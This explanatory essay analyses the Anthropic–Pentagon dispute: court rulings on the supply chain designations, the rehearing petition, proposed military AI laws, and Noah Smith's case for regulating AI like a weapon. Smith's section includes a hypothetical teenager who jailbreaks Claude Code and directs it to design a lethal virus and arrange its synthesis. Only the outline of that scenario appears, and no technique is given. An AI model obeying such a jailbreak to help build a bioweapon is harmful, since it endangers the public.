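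The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. It said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk either way. Lin did not believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. The government's lawyers had also written that the Pentagon, whatever its contractual rights, feared hidden changes to Claude. Lin reasoned that if this was true, signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic, so the refusal alone did not explain the punishment.

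She found that the more lenient test from cases like *Umbehr* didn't apply, because telling the whole economy to shun a company is an exercise of government power, not a customer's decision. She wrote that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

The Fifth Amendment claim rested on the rule that the government may not damage a company's reputation and take away a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for federal work, without a fair process. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have changed the outcome because the Pentagon misunderstood the technology. The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the company could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. An emergency might have excused the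 delay, but the government did not show that there was one.

Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies." The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic fewer protections.

She also held that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read "sabotage" and the words around it as covering covert acts and hacking, which do not include a company publicly announcing its terms. In her view, a vendor also does not become an "adversary" by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly. She wrote that the government's reading was "breathtakingly broad" and would let the secretary exclude any supplier he found too arrogant to trust.

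The Pentagon also skipped steps. Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, so the official who had been bargaining with Anthropic also judged how dangerous it was. Michael said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. He wrote his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation a day later. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

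The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorized it, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She pointed out that he had never withdrawn the post and that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

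Anthropic lost its broadest claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers when he told every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that a few passing references to purchasing statutes were not enough to prove this. She ruled that Treasury, State, Homeland Security and several other agencies had acted unlawfully by cutting the company off on Trump's orders, but she rejected some claims against the remaining agencies. Five, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, had taken only provisional steps, so Anthropic lost one of its claims against them. Four others, including the Federal Reserve, had done nothing.

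Presidents may have some power to issue a government-wide order like Trump's, but Lin found this one illegal because of his reasons for issuing it and because Anthropic had no chance to respond. Her ruling neither requires the Pentagon to buy Claude nor stops it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered Anthropic's case. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In early June the Pentagon ruled on Anthropic's request to reconsider the exclusion, and the company challenged that decision too.

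In the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined, Judge Katsas drew his evidence of risk largely from Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude. The company has disabled some tasks altogether, such as making biological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow what it calls a constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives the model "identity, character, values, and personality." A company that describes its product this way can hardly say that those values will never affect what the product does. The built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for.

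The majority also found that the disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as intended. Lin had seen that disagreement as only a question from one executive to a contractor, which had no consequences.

Anthropic argued that Section 4713 is about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected this argument, writing that the statute is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes the opinion directly. The majority gave the verbs in the definition their neutral dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" something is to skillfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" something is to decline to grant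 or allow it. Anthropic arranges Claude's design so that the model declines certain tasks, so by these definitions it manipulates the design to deny a function.

One practical argument for this reading is that if a model refuses a task during a battle, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether its maker was malicious or principled. The majority also thought courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

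But the majority's reading makes the definition broad. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack that screens the Pentagon's use of its models. Under that reading, OpenAI also arranges its product to decline things a government user might want. The secretary doesn't have to exclude every company that fits the definition, but he can apparently choose among nearly all the major vendors. To exclude one, he would still have to find that doing so was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

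Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded that Anthropic did not fit the definition, because Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, the majority had made a supply chain risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Under that reading, such a contractor would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her vote makes the case harder to explain by party, since George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed her.

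Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate design choice, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malice, since both are already deliberate. The best argument for the majority is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010. But widening the group of people who might commit sabotage doesn't turn an openly stated contract term into sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

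The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found the process fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then let the company contest them. Lin had rejected a similar argument about the Section 3252 designation because a chance to object afterwards is enough only in an emergency. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* reports that the company objects to the Pentagon's June decision on the same ground, saying it could not repair the defects in the original designation.

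### Retaliation or a contract dispute

On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had focused more on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms than on its views on regulation. A court could find that officials did not care about the company's support for regulation and still suspect that they punished it for criticizing them publicly.

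The timing gives Katsas some support. When Hegseth made his threat on February 24, Amodei had already published his essay and spoken to the *New York Times*. Yet Hegseth told Anthropic it could avoid the threatened action by accepting "all lawful uses" by Friday. He did not ask Amodei to retract anything or stop giving interviews. It seems unlikely that Hegseth would have made the designation that week if the company had signed, despite what his lawyers later wrote about hidden changes.

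But a customer who cannot get the term he wants usually buys from someone else. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but not why the housing finance agency and the personnel office had to stop using it, or why a company that supplied the Army should have to end its private business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation of those measures is much more convincing. They resemble the conduct alleged in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which she cited. The gun group said a New York official had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed.

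Each court may therefore be partly right, since they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, the measure most closely connected to the contract. Lin also reviewed the president's order and the contractor ban. The rulings do conflict over the designation itself, which Lin called retaliation and the D.C. Circuit called procurement. Hegseth made both formal findings on March 3, after the same negotiations, and the government relied heavily on Michael's account to defend each.

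### What a contractor can do now

Both rulings can be in force at once because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under Section 4713, so Lin's court could not review that exclusion. A D.C. Circuit decision also does not bind a federal court in California, which is bound by Ninth Circuit precedent. The Pentagon needs only one valid exclusion to keep Claude out, and losing Section 3252 made little practical difference because Section 4713 covers more of its systems than Section 3252 does.

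Suppose a company builds logistics software for the Pentagon, the Treasury and a chain of supermarkets. It cannot put Claude into the Pentagon's version, because the restriction covers defense contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company may build Claude into the supermarkets' version and use it for its own payroll, because Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis. It may also offer the Treasury a version with Claude. The Treasury may choose another product, but Lin held that the department acted unlawfully when it dropped Anthropic on Trump's orders.

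It is harder to say whether the company's engineers may use Claude to write code that ends up in the Pentagon's version. The finished software would contain no AI model. But in March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense companies, so a careful lawyer would probably tell the engineers to use something else.

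In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If enough contractors stop for fear of losing Pentagon work, Hegseth will get much of the boycott he had no authority to order.

The same fear was already affecting Anthropic before Lin first blocked the government's measures on March 26. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.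 These are the company's own figures. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her order was protecting the company by then.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic's October 13 petition asks the three judges to reconsider, or else all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case "en banc." Courts rarely agree to this. The company has to show that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings or that the case is exceptionally important, and it argues both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, according to the petition, the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court's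 own August decision about Hesai may help the argument about notice, since it would be odd for a Chinese company on a military blacklist to have a better right to a hearing than an American one.

A week later, Anthropic's supporters filed briefs. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that they included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and secretary of defense, along with other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, and the theologians argued that it agrees with Catholic teaching. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and the libertarian Cato Institute had supported the company earlier in the case, while the only outside brief for the Pentagon came from Thayer. So many former officials would not have backed Anthropic if its argument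 were hostile to the military. But their support does not settle the question before the court, which is what a 2018 statute means.

On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, but the court had not yet announced its decision. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

The California case could also continue. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government would normally have 60 days to appeal the August ruling, and it is unclear whether it has done so. If it has, the Ninth Circuit might agree with Lin that officials punished Anthropic for its speech. Two appeals courts would then have disagreed about the same dispute, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

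A decision to rehear the case would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but Anthropic would remain excluded until the full court ruled, because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion.

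## Max Tegmark's argument about missing laws, and what Congress could do

When the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its two limits, the company could cite a contract but no statute. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, thinks AI companies are partly responsible. He argues that they resisted binding rules and offered voluntary promises instead, so no law backed Anthropic up when the government pressured it.

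### Promises instead of rules

In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. If a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen, the inspector can stop him from selling any sandwiches. But if he says that instead of sandwiches he will release superintelligent robots he can't control, the inspector has to let him go ahead. Tegmark wants AI companies to show that a product is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. Some object that rules would help China win, which he dismisses as a lobbyists' talking point because, he says, China has already cracked down harder on its AI companies than the United States has on its own.

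The record of voluntary promises gives his argument some support. Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Anthropic gave up a larger promise in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the company had pledged never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It replaced the pledge with looser commitments, such as publishing risk reports. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan's explanation that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

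Kaplan's explanation is close to Tegmark's own argument. A company that stops alone falls behind competitors that carry on, so a promise to stop is hard to keep unless a law binds everyone. But in the same week Anthropic kept its two military limits even though doing so led to the ban, so a voluntary promise can hold under great pressure. Outsiders still cannot tell beforehand which promises a company will keep when keeping them harms it.

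### Anthropic's record on regulation

The charge of resisting binding rules fits Anthropic less well than it fits some of its rivals. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would reduce the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill.

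Anthropic took a clearer position in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times*, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a tax and spending bill. MeriTalk reports that Trump and leading Republicans later tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but it was not in the final text. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

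That November, Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, according to Fortune (2025). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," a point Hegseth made against him three months later.

An Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarizes a post that accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying against strong AI rules and quietly retreating from safety commitments. The changes to SB 1047 give some support to the lobbying charge. Amodei has written that regulators often lack the information they need, and that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them. This is a fair reason to be careful about the details of a law, but any company that wants to delay regulation can make the same argument.

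David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, makes the opposite criticism of Anthropic, saying that Amodei wants a department of motor vehicles for AI. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt small firms.

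In May, Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they favored a draft executive order that would have set up voluntary vetting of new models. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a late push against it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic was more willing to accept oversight than they were, but voluntary vetting is much closer to a promise than to the inspections Tegmark wants.

### Whether such laws would have bound the Pentagon

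Even if AI companies had welcomed every safety bill, those bills would probably not have protected Anthropic's two limits. An inspection before release governs what a company may sell, but not how a government customer may use the product afterwards.

AI laws also often exempt defense. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest such law, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The state laws that Anthropic defended in 2025 could not have restrained the Pentagon either, because the US Constitution generally bars states from regulating how federal agencies do their work.

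A safety law might still have helped Anthropic indirectly. If a regulator had approved Claude for analyzing intelligence but not for selecting targets, Amodei could have cited that decision instead of his own judgment. But the law would have to cover military versions of a model, and it would help much more with autonomous weapons than with surveillance, because Anthropic's objection to surveillance was not about reliability.

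The AI companies' lobbying also does not explain why Congress has not restricted the trade in personal data. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order. The resistance came mostly from the government itself. The Biden administration said the bill would damage intelligence and police work, and the Senate never voted on it. If the bill had become law, the Pentagon might have had much less purchased data to argue about with Anthropic two years later.

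Tegmark's account of the companies' lobbying explains the lack of general AI regulation better than it explains Anthropic's position in February. His proposed remedy is more relevant to the dispute. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), published on the day of the ban, he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting the same red lines, but wrote that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy." He asked lawmakers to put those red lines into law.

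A law on autonomous weapons that satisfied Anthropic might not satisfy Tegmark. Amodei wants to wait until the weapons are reliable, while Tegmark wants the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous ones even if they work. He argues that they could escalate a conflict by accident and would spread easily, giving terrorists and hostile states a cheap means of assassination.

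Because the Pentagon's contracts allow "any lawful use," a statute that barred the department from a particular use would immediately exclude that use from all of them. Vendors would not have to renegotiate, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers.

### What a contract can do in place of a law

Until Congress acts, most of the specific rules for military AI will come from contracts. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), the procurement scholar who analyzed OpenAI's published clauses, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but badly inadequate. She thinks the underlying mistake is expecting purchasing agreements to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force, and she sees the fight over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI as a symptom of that mistake.

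Contracts do have advantages. Two parties can agree on one in days, fit it to a particular model and change it when the next version arrives. A contract can also give the vendor technical control over its model, which may stop a violation as it happens. For this reason, Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its deal.

But that protection depends on the Pentagon continuing to tolerate it. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models free of usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If she is right, the Pentagon could eventually object to OpenAI's safeguards as it objected to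 Anthropic's contract terms.

A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Even when a contract contains a limit, the government gets to interpret it first. A vendor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling, and under ordinary procurement rules the remedy is usually money.

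Suppose an agency breaks its contract by using a model to profile everyone in a city, and a tribunal rules for the vendor two years later. The vendor might receive some compensation, though it would struggle to show that the profiling caused it any loss. The contract was meant to protect the residents' privacy, but they were never parties to it and would receive nothing.

Ending the contract would not undo the profiling either, and it might not stop the agency from using the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

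The public has little say in these agreements. Altman announced OpenAI's amended surveillance terms on social media. By contrast, an agency writing a regulation would normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments, and a legislature would have to vote.

The government can also use procurement to spread its policy. A draft General Services Administration clause for civilian agencies includes an "any lawful" purpose requirement that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its demands on vendors can become rules for the industry. A company that builds one model for many customers may find it easier to loosen the model's restrictions for all of them.

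Congress could require every Pentagon AI contract to include the same limit. Congress would then have voted on the limit, and it would apply to every vendor, which would also answer Palmer Luckey's complaint about a patchwork of terms.

### Bills on the military's use of AI

People who disagree about Anthropic often agree that Congress should decide. Michael appealed to Congress's authority when he criticized the company, and Ben Thompson wants new laws on surveillance. Daniel Castro of the technology think tank ITIF wrote shortly before the ban that neither pressure from the executive branch nor private contract terms should settle the matter (ITIF, 2026). A commentary in Lawfare adds the practical point that only legislation can survive a change of AI supplier or president.

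Congress has turned military policy into law before. In the defense bill for fiscal 2016, it limited interrogators across the government to the techniques in an Army manual and required the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. It could similarly write Directive 3000.09's central requirements for autonomous weapons into law, and the Pentagon could then no longer weaken them without a vote in Congress.

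Two Democratic senators have proposed outright prohibitions. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI in three ways, including to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must stay with people, whatever the merits of AI, because they are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide." Better models would weaken Amodei's argument but not this one.

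Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. According to Gizmodo, it would also prohibit some uses of AI for mass surveillance, require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, and protect whistleblowers. The bill therefore addresses both of the uses Anthropic sought to restrict. Investigators could use the records to reconstruct a decision afterwards, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

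A bill from the minority party rarely passes on its own, so supporters of limits have focused on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. The House and Senate have written quite different versions for fiscal 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10. Liang says it emphasizes human judgment and makes people ultimately responsible, but also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The provisions mostly follow language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. They would let the Pentagon build fully autonomous weapons under rules, whereas Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of such weapons altogether.

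The Senate's rules would cover software that helps plan attacks as well as weapons. Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners now ask AI to work out which targets to attack and with what, and that the Pentagon would need some governance around those tools too (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

This part of the bill addresses a danger that Anthropic's limit did not cover. Just Security similarly criticizes the public debate for concentrating on autonomous weapons when other military uses of AI can also harm civilians. The strike on the school in Minab is an example. Small Wars Journal (2026), reporting on a related amendment from Senator Mark Kelly, cites a writer named Baker who blames the strike on an out-of-date record in the Maven targeting system. "People failed to update a database," Baker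 wrote, while others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve each strike would not have been enough, but requiring checks on the age of target records might have helped.

The draft House bill covered AI training for staff, faster adoption of AI models and updates to the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. It did not strengthen human control over those weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that prefers the Senate's approach. The full House passed its $1.15 trillion bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

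The human control provisions have some support outside the Democratic Party. Vice President JD Vance has said that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition including a former Army general counsel and a former Pentagon AI policy director wrote to the armed services committees after his remarks, asking them to put that principle into the bill.

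In early December 2026 there was no sign of a final bill. Senate Democrats blocked the measure in July over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* does not list a compromise text. A deal could still come quickly, since the previous year's compromise was published in early December. If negotiators don't reach one before the current Congress ends in early January, both versions expire and the next Congress has to start again.

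On October 22, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to use the bill to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI. At the time, negotiators could still add the Senate's rules to the final text or remove them.

An October bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would instead require vendors with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department about their security and the behavior of their models. Vendors would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and material flaws or worrying conduct within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to disclose who has access to a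 model's training and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

This bill would impose these duties on vendors and would not restrict what the Pentagon does with a model. It would, however, address the fear of hidden changes that the government cited against Anthropic. The Pentagon could routinely ask any large vendor, including those it trusts, how it trains its models. If officials had received such reports about Claude, they would have had better evidence than one executive's question to a contractor, and perhaps less reason to use a supply chain designation.

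### Delay, secrecy and permissive laws

Congress is slow even when most people agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation found in a poll that 75 percent of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, yet the bill that might require it stalled over a war. A statute that named particular kinds of software could be out of date before it took effect. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by prohibiting an act, such as searching purchased location records about Americans in bulk, with any software. They also revisit the defense bill every year, so they could correct a mistake sooner than in most laws.

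A defense bill may also do little about surveillance, because the armed services committees write the NDAA while the intelligence and judiciary committees handle most surveillance law. Congress could settle much of the dispute over weapons without addressing purchased data, the issue that probably ended Anthropic's talks.

Passing a law does not guarantee that the Pentagon will follow it. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantanamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but by then the exchange was over. Even when the Pentagon complies, a weak provision may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the previous defense bill created a steering committee on AI with no dedicated staff or budget, so its busy senior members may hand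 the work to less powerful subordinates.

Congress can put pressure on officials who ignore it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But lawmakers need to know about a violation before they can punish it, and they can be misled about classified programs, as the Senate was in 2013 about the NSA's collection of phone records. The HALO Act's records and whistleblower protections would help. Lawmakers could also require vendors with cleared staff, such as OpenAI, to report suspected violations to the committees that oversee the military. Vendors would then not have to decide for themselves which operations to allow.

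Congress might also permit uses that a vendor would refuse. This is realistic, given the Senate committee's endorsement of lethal autonomous weapons, and lawmakers might decide that buying location data is worth the loss of privacy. Anthropic could still lobby for a stricter law or decline the work. But if Congress had openly debated and approved a use, the company would have a much weaker case for selling Claude to the Pentagon while forbidding that use, because it could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

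## Noah Smith's question: why AI is not regulated like a weapon

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon distracted from a bigger problem. About a week after the ban, he argued in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that no government will let private companies keep control of AI once it becomes a decisive weapon. He also asked why the United States lets almost anyone use it in the meantime.

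### The state's monopoly on force

Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly on force. If a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer enforce its laws or protect the public. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect the most advanced AI to become as powerful as a nuclear bomb, and no government would let a company own a nuclear bomb. Smith concludes that no state can grant a company's demand for full control of such an AI.

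He then imagines that one company builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and that the AI stays obedient. Whoever ran that company would be "the Emperor of Earth." If several companies succeeded, a few executives would rule as warlords and governments would answer to them. Smith considers Amodei a friend and calls the Trump administration lawless, but he still thinks AI companies must either try to overthrow the state or submit to it.

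This argument is most convincing as a prediction about AI that does not exist yet. In February 2026 Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of a model that the military was already running on classified networks, where the company could not switch it off. It was not demanding full control of anything like a nuclear bomb. A commenter on Noahpinion pointed out that if Amodei tried to make himself a dictator, the military could cut the power to his data centers. That would work against today's Claude, though perhaps not against a future system with copies in many countries.

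Smith's word "submit" is also ambiguous, because a state includes courts and a legislature as well as an army. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but it offered to keep supplying Claude during the handover and took its complaint to federal court, which a rebel militia would be unlikely to do. Another reader argued that the state's monopoly on force doesn't settle the matter, because in a country of laws, the law limits how the state may use that force. Smith is probably right that no state will willingly give up its monopoly, but a company can accept that monopoly and still insist that the government follow its own laws.

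### An angry teenager with an AI agent

The second half of the essay is about private individuals. Smith imagines a teenager named Eric who decides to destroy civilization after his high school crush rejects him. Eric finds instructions online for a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and uses it on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He tells the agent to design a deadly form of Covid with a long incubation period, then to find a lab that will make a sample and mail it to him.

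Smith admits that society tolerates some dangerous machines because they are useful. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, but controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy, and keeping AI agents from the public would also be costly. But he suspects the real reason agents lack such rules is that nobody has yet used one for mass killing. He compares this to airliners, saying the world did not realize how destructive they could be until September 11, 2001.

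A biomedical researcher answered that Eric's plan would fail at the lab, because making such a virus takes a high-security laboratory with human staff, and governments tightly control both the laboratories and the materials. If so, the lab is the best place to stop Eric, since the controls there work whichever AI model he uses.

The cyberattacks Smith warned about would not require a lab, and his warning looks stronger now than when he wrote it. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusually powerful hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to encryption standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

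The comparison with weapons therefore supports two aims. One is to keep companies from becoming more powerful than the state. The other is to protect the public from anyone who has a dangerous AI, which could include the state itself.

Weapons law protects the public much less when the government holds the weapon. When Congress stopped civilians from buying new machine guns in 1986, it exempted the police and the military. A similar law for AI would limit Eric but leave the Pentagon free to do both things Anthropic objected to. A closer precedent for Anthropic's limits is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bars governments from making or stockpiling germ weapons.

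### What weapons rules would mean for a model

A government that wanted to treat AI as a weapon could license the companies that make it, restrict who may have it, keep it secret, own it or control its export. All of these would be difficult because models are easy to copy, most of their uses are civilian, and some developers publish their models' weights. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

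Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a company needs a federal license to make guns for sale. The license covers the business, so the company does not need new approval for every rifle it designs. Anthropic could easily get a license like that, but the license would reveal little about whether the next Claude was safe. To determine that, a regulator would have to examine each model, as the FDA does with new drugs.

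Even then, a US license would not bind a foreign developer that published its weights abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that even if a developer trains such a model not to hack, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to do so. Licensing could also face a First Amendment challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include speech protections either way.

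Other rules restrict who may own weapons and which weapons they may own. Federal law bars most people with felony convictions from having guns, and licensed dealers must check buyers' backgrounds. Federal law lets a civilian own a tank with a working main gun after registering the gun and paying a tax, although some states forbid it, so Smith overstates the rule when he writes that nobody may own one. Civilians may not own nuclear bombs.

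A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can supervise customers better than a gun dealer can, because it can see what they do with the model and end their access. But it would first have to check the identities of a huge number of people, most of whom want help with something harmless. Eric could avoid the check by downloading an open-weight model. One reader asked Smith which rule would stop Eric without depriving everyone else of the benefits of AI, and admitted to finding no good answer after a year of thought.

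Secrecy has been central to controlling nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Secrecy suits a model like Claude fairly well, because the public can use it over the internet without seeing the weights. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, no secrecy order can recall the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the developer loses control of the weights at that point.

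State ownership would go furthest toward preserving the government's monopoly on force. The US government owns its nuclear weapons and the plants that assemble them, although companies run the plants under contract. It lets private companies own nuclear power stations, partly because ordinary reactor fuel isn't enriched enough to make a bomb. Claude's civilian and military abilities are much harder to separate, so a government that took over the model would also take over a tool that businesses use every day.

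Nationalization might also give the government only a temporary lead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if open models can roughly match the best ones within a few quarters, parts of the AI business are becoming a commodity. Nationalization would rule out Smith's warlords, but it would not protect the public from the government as the new owner.

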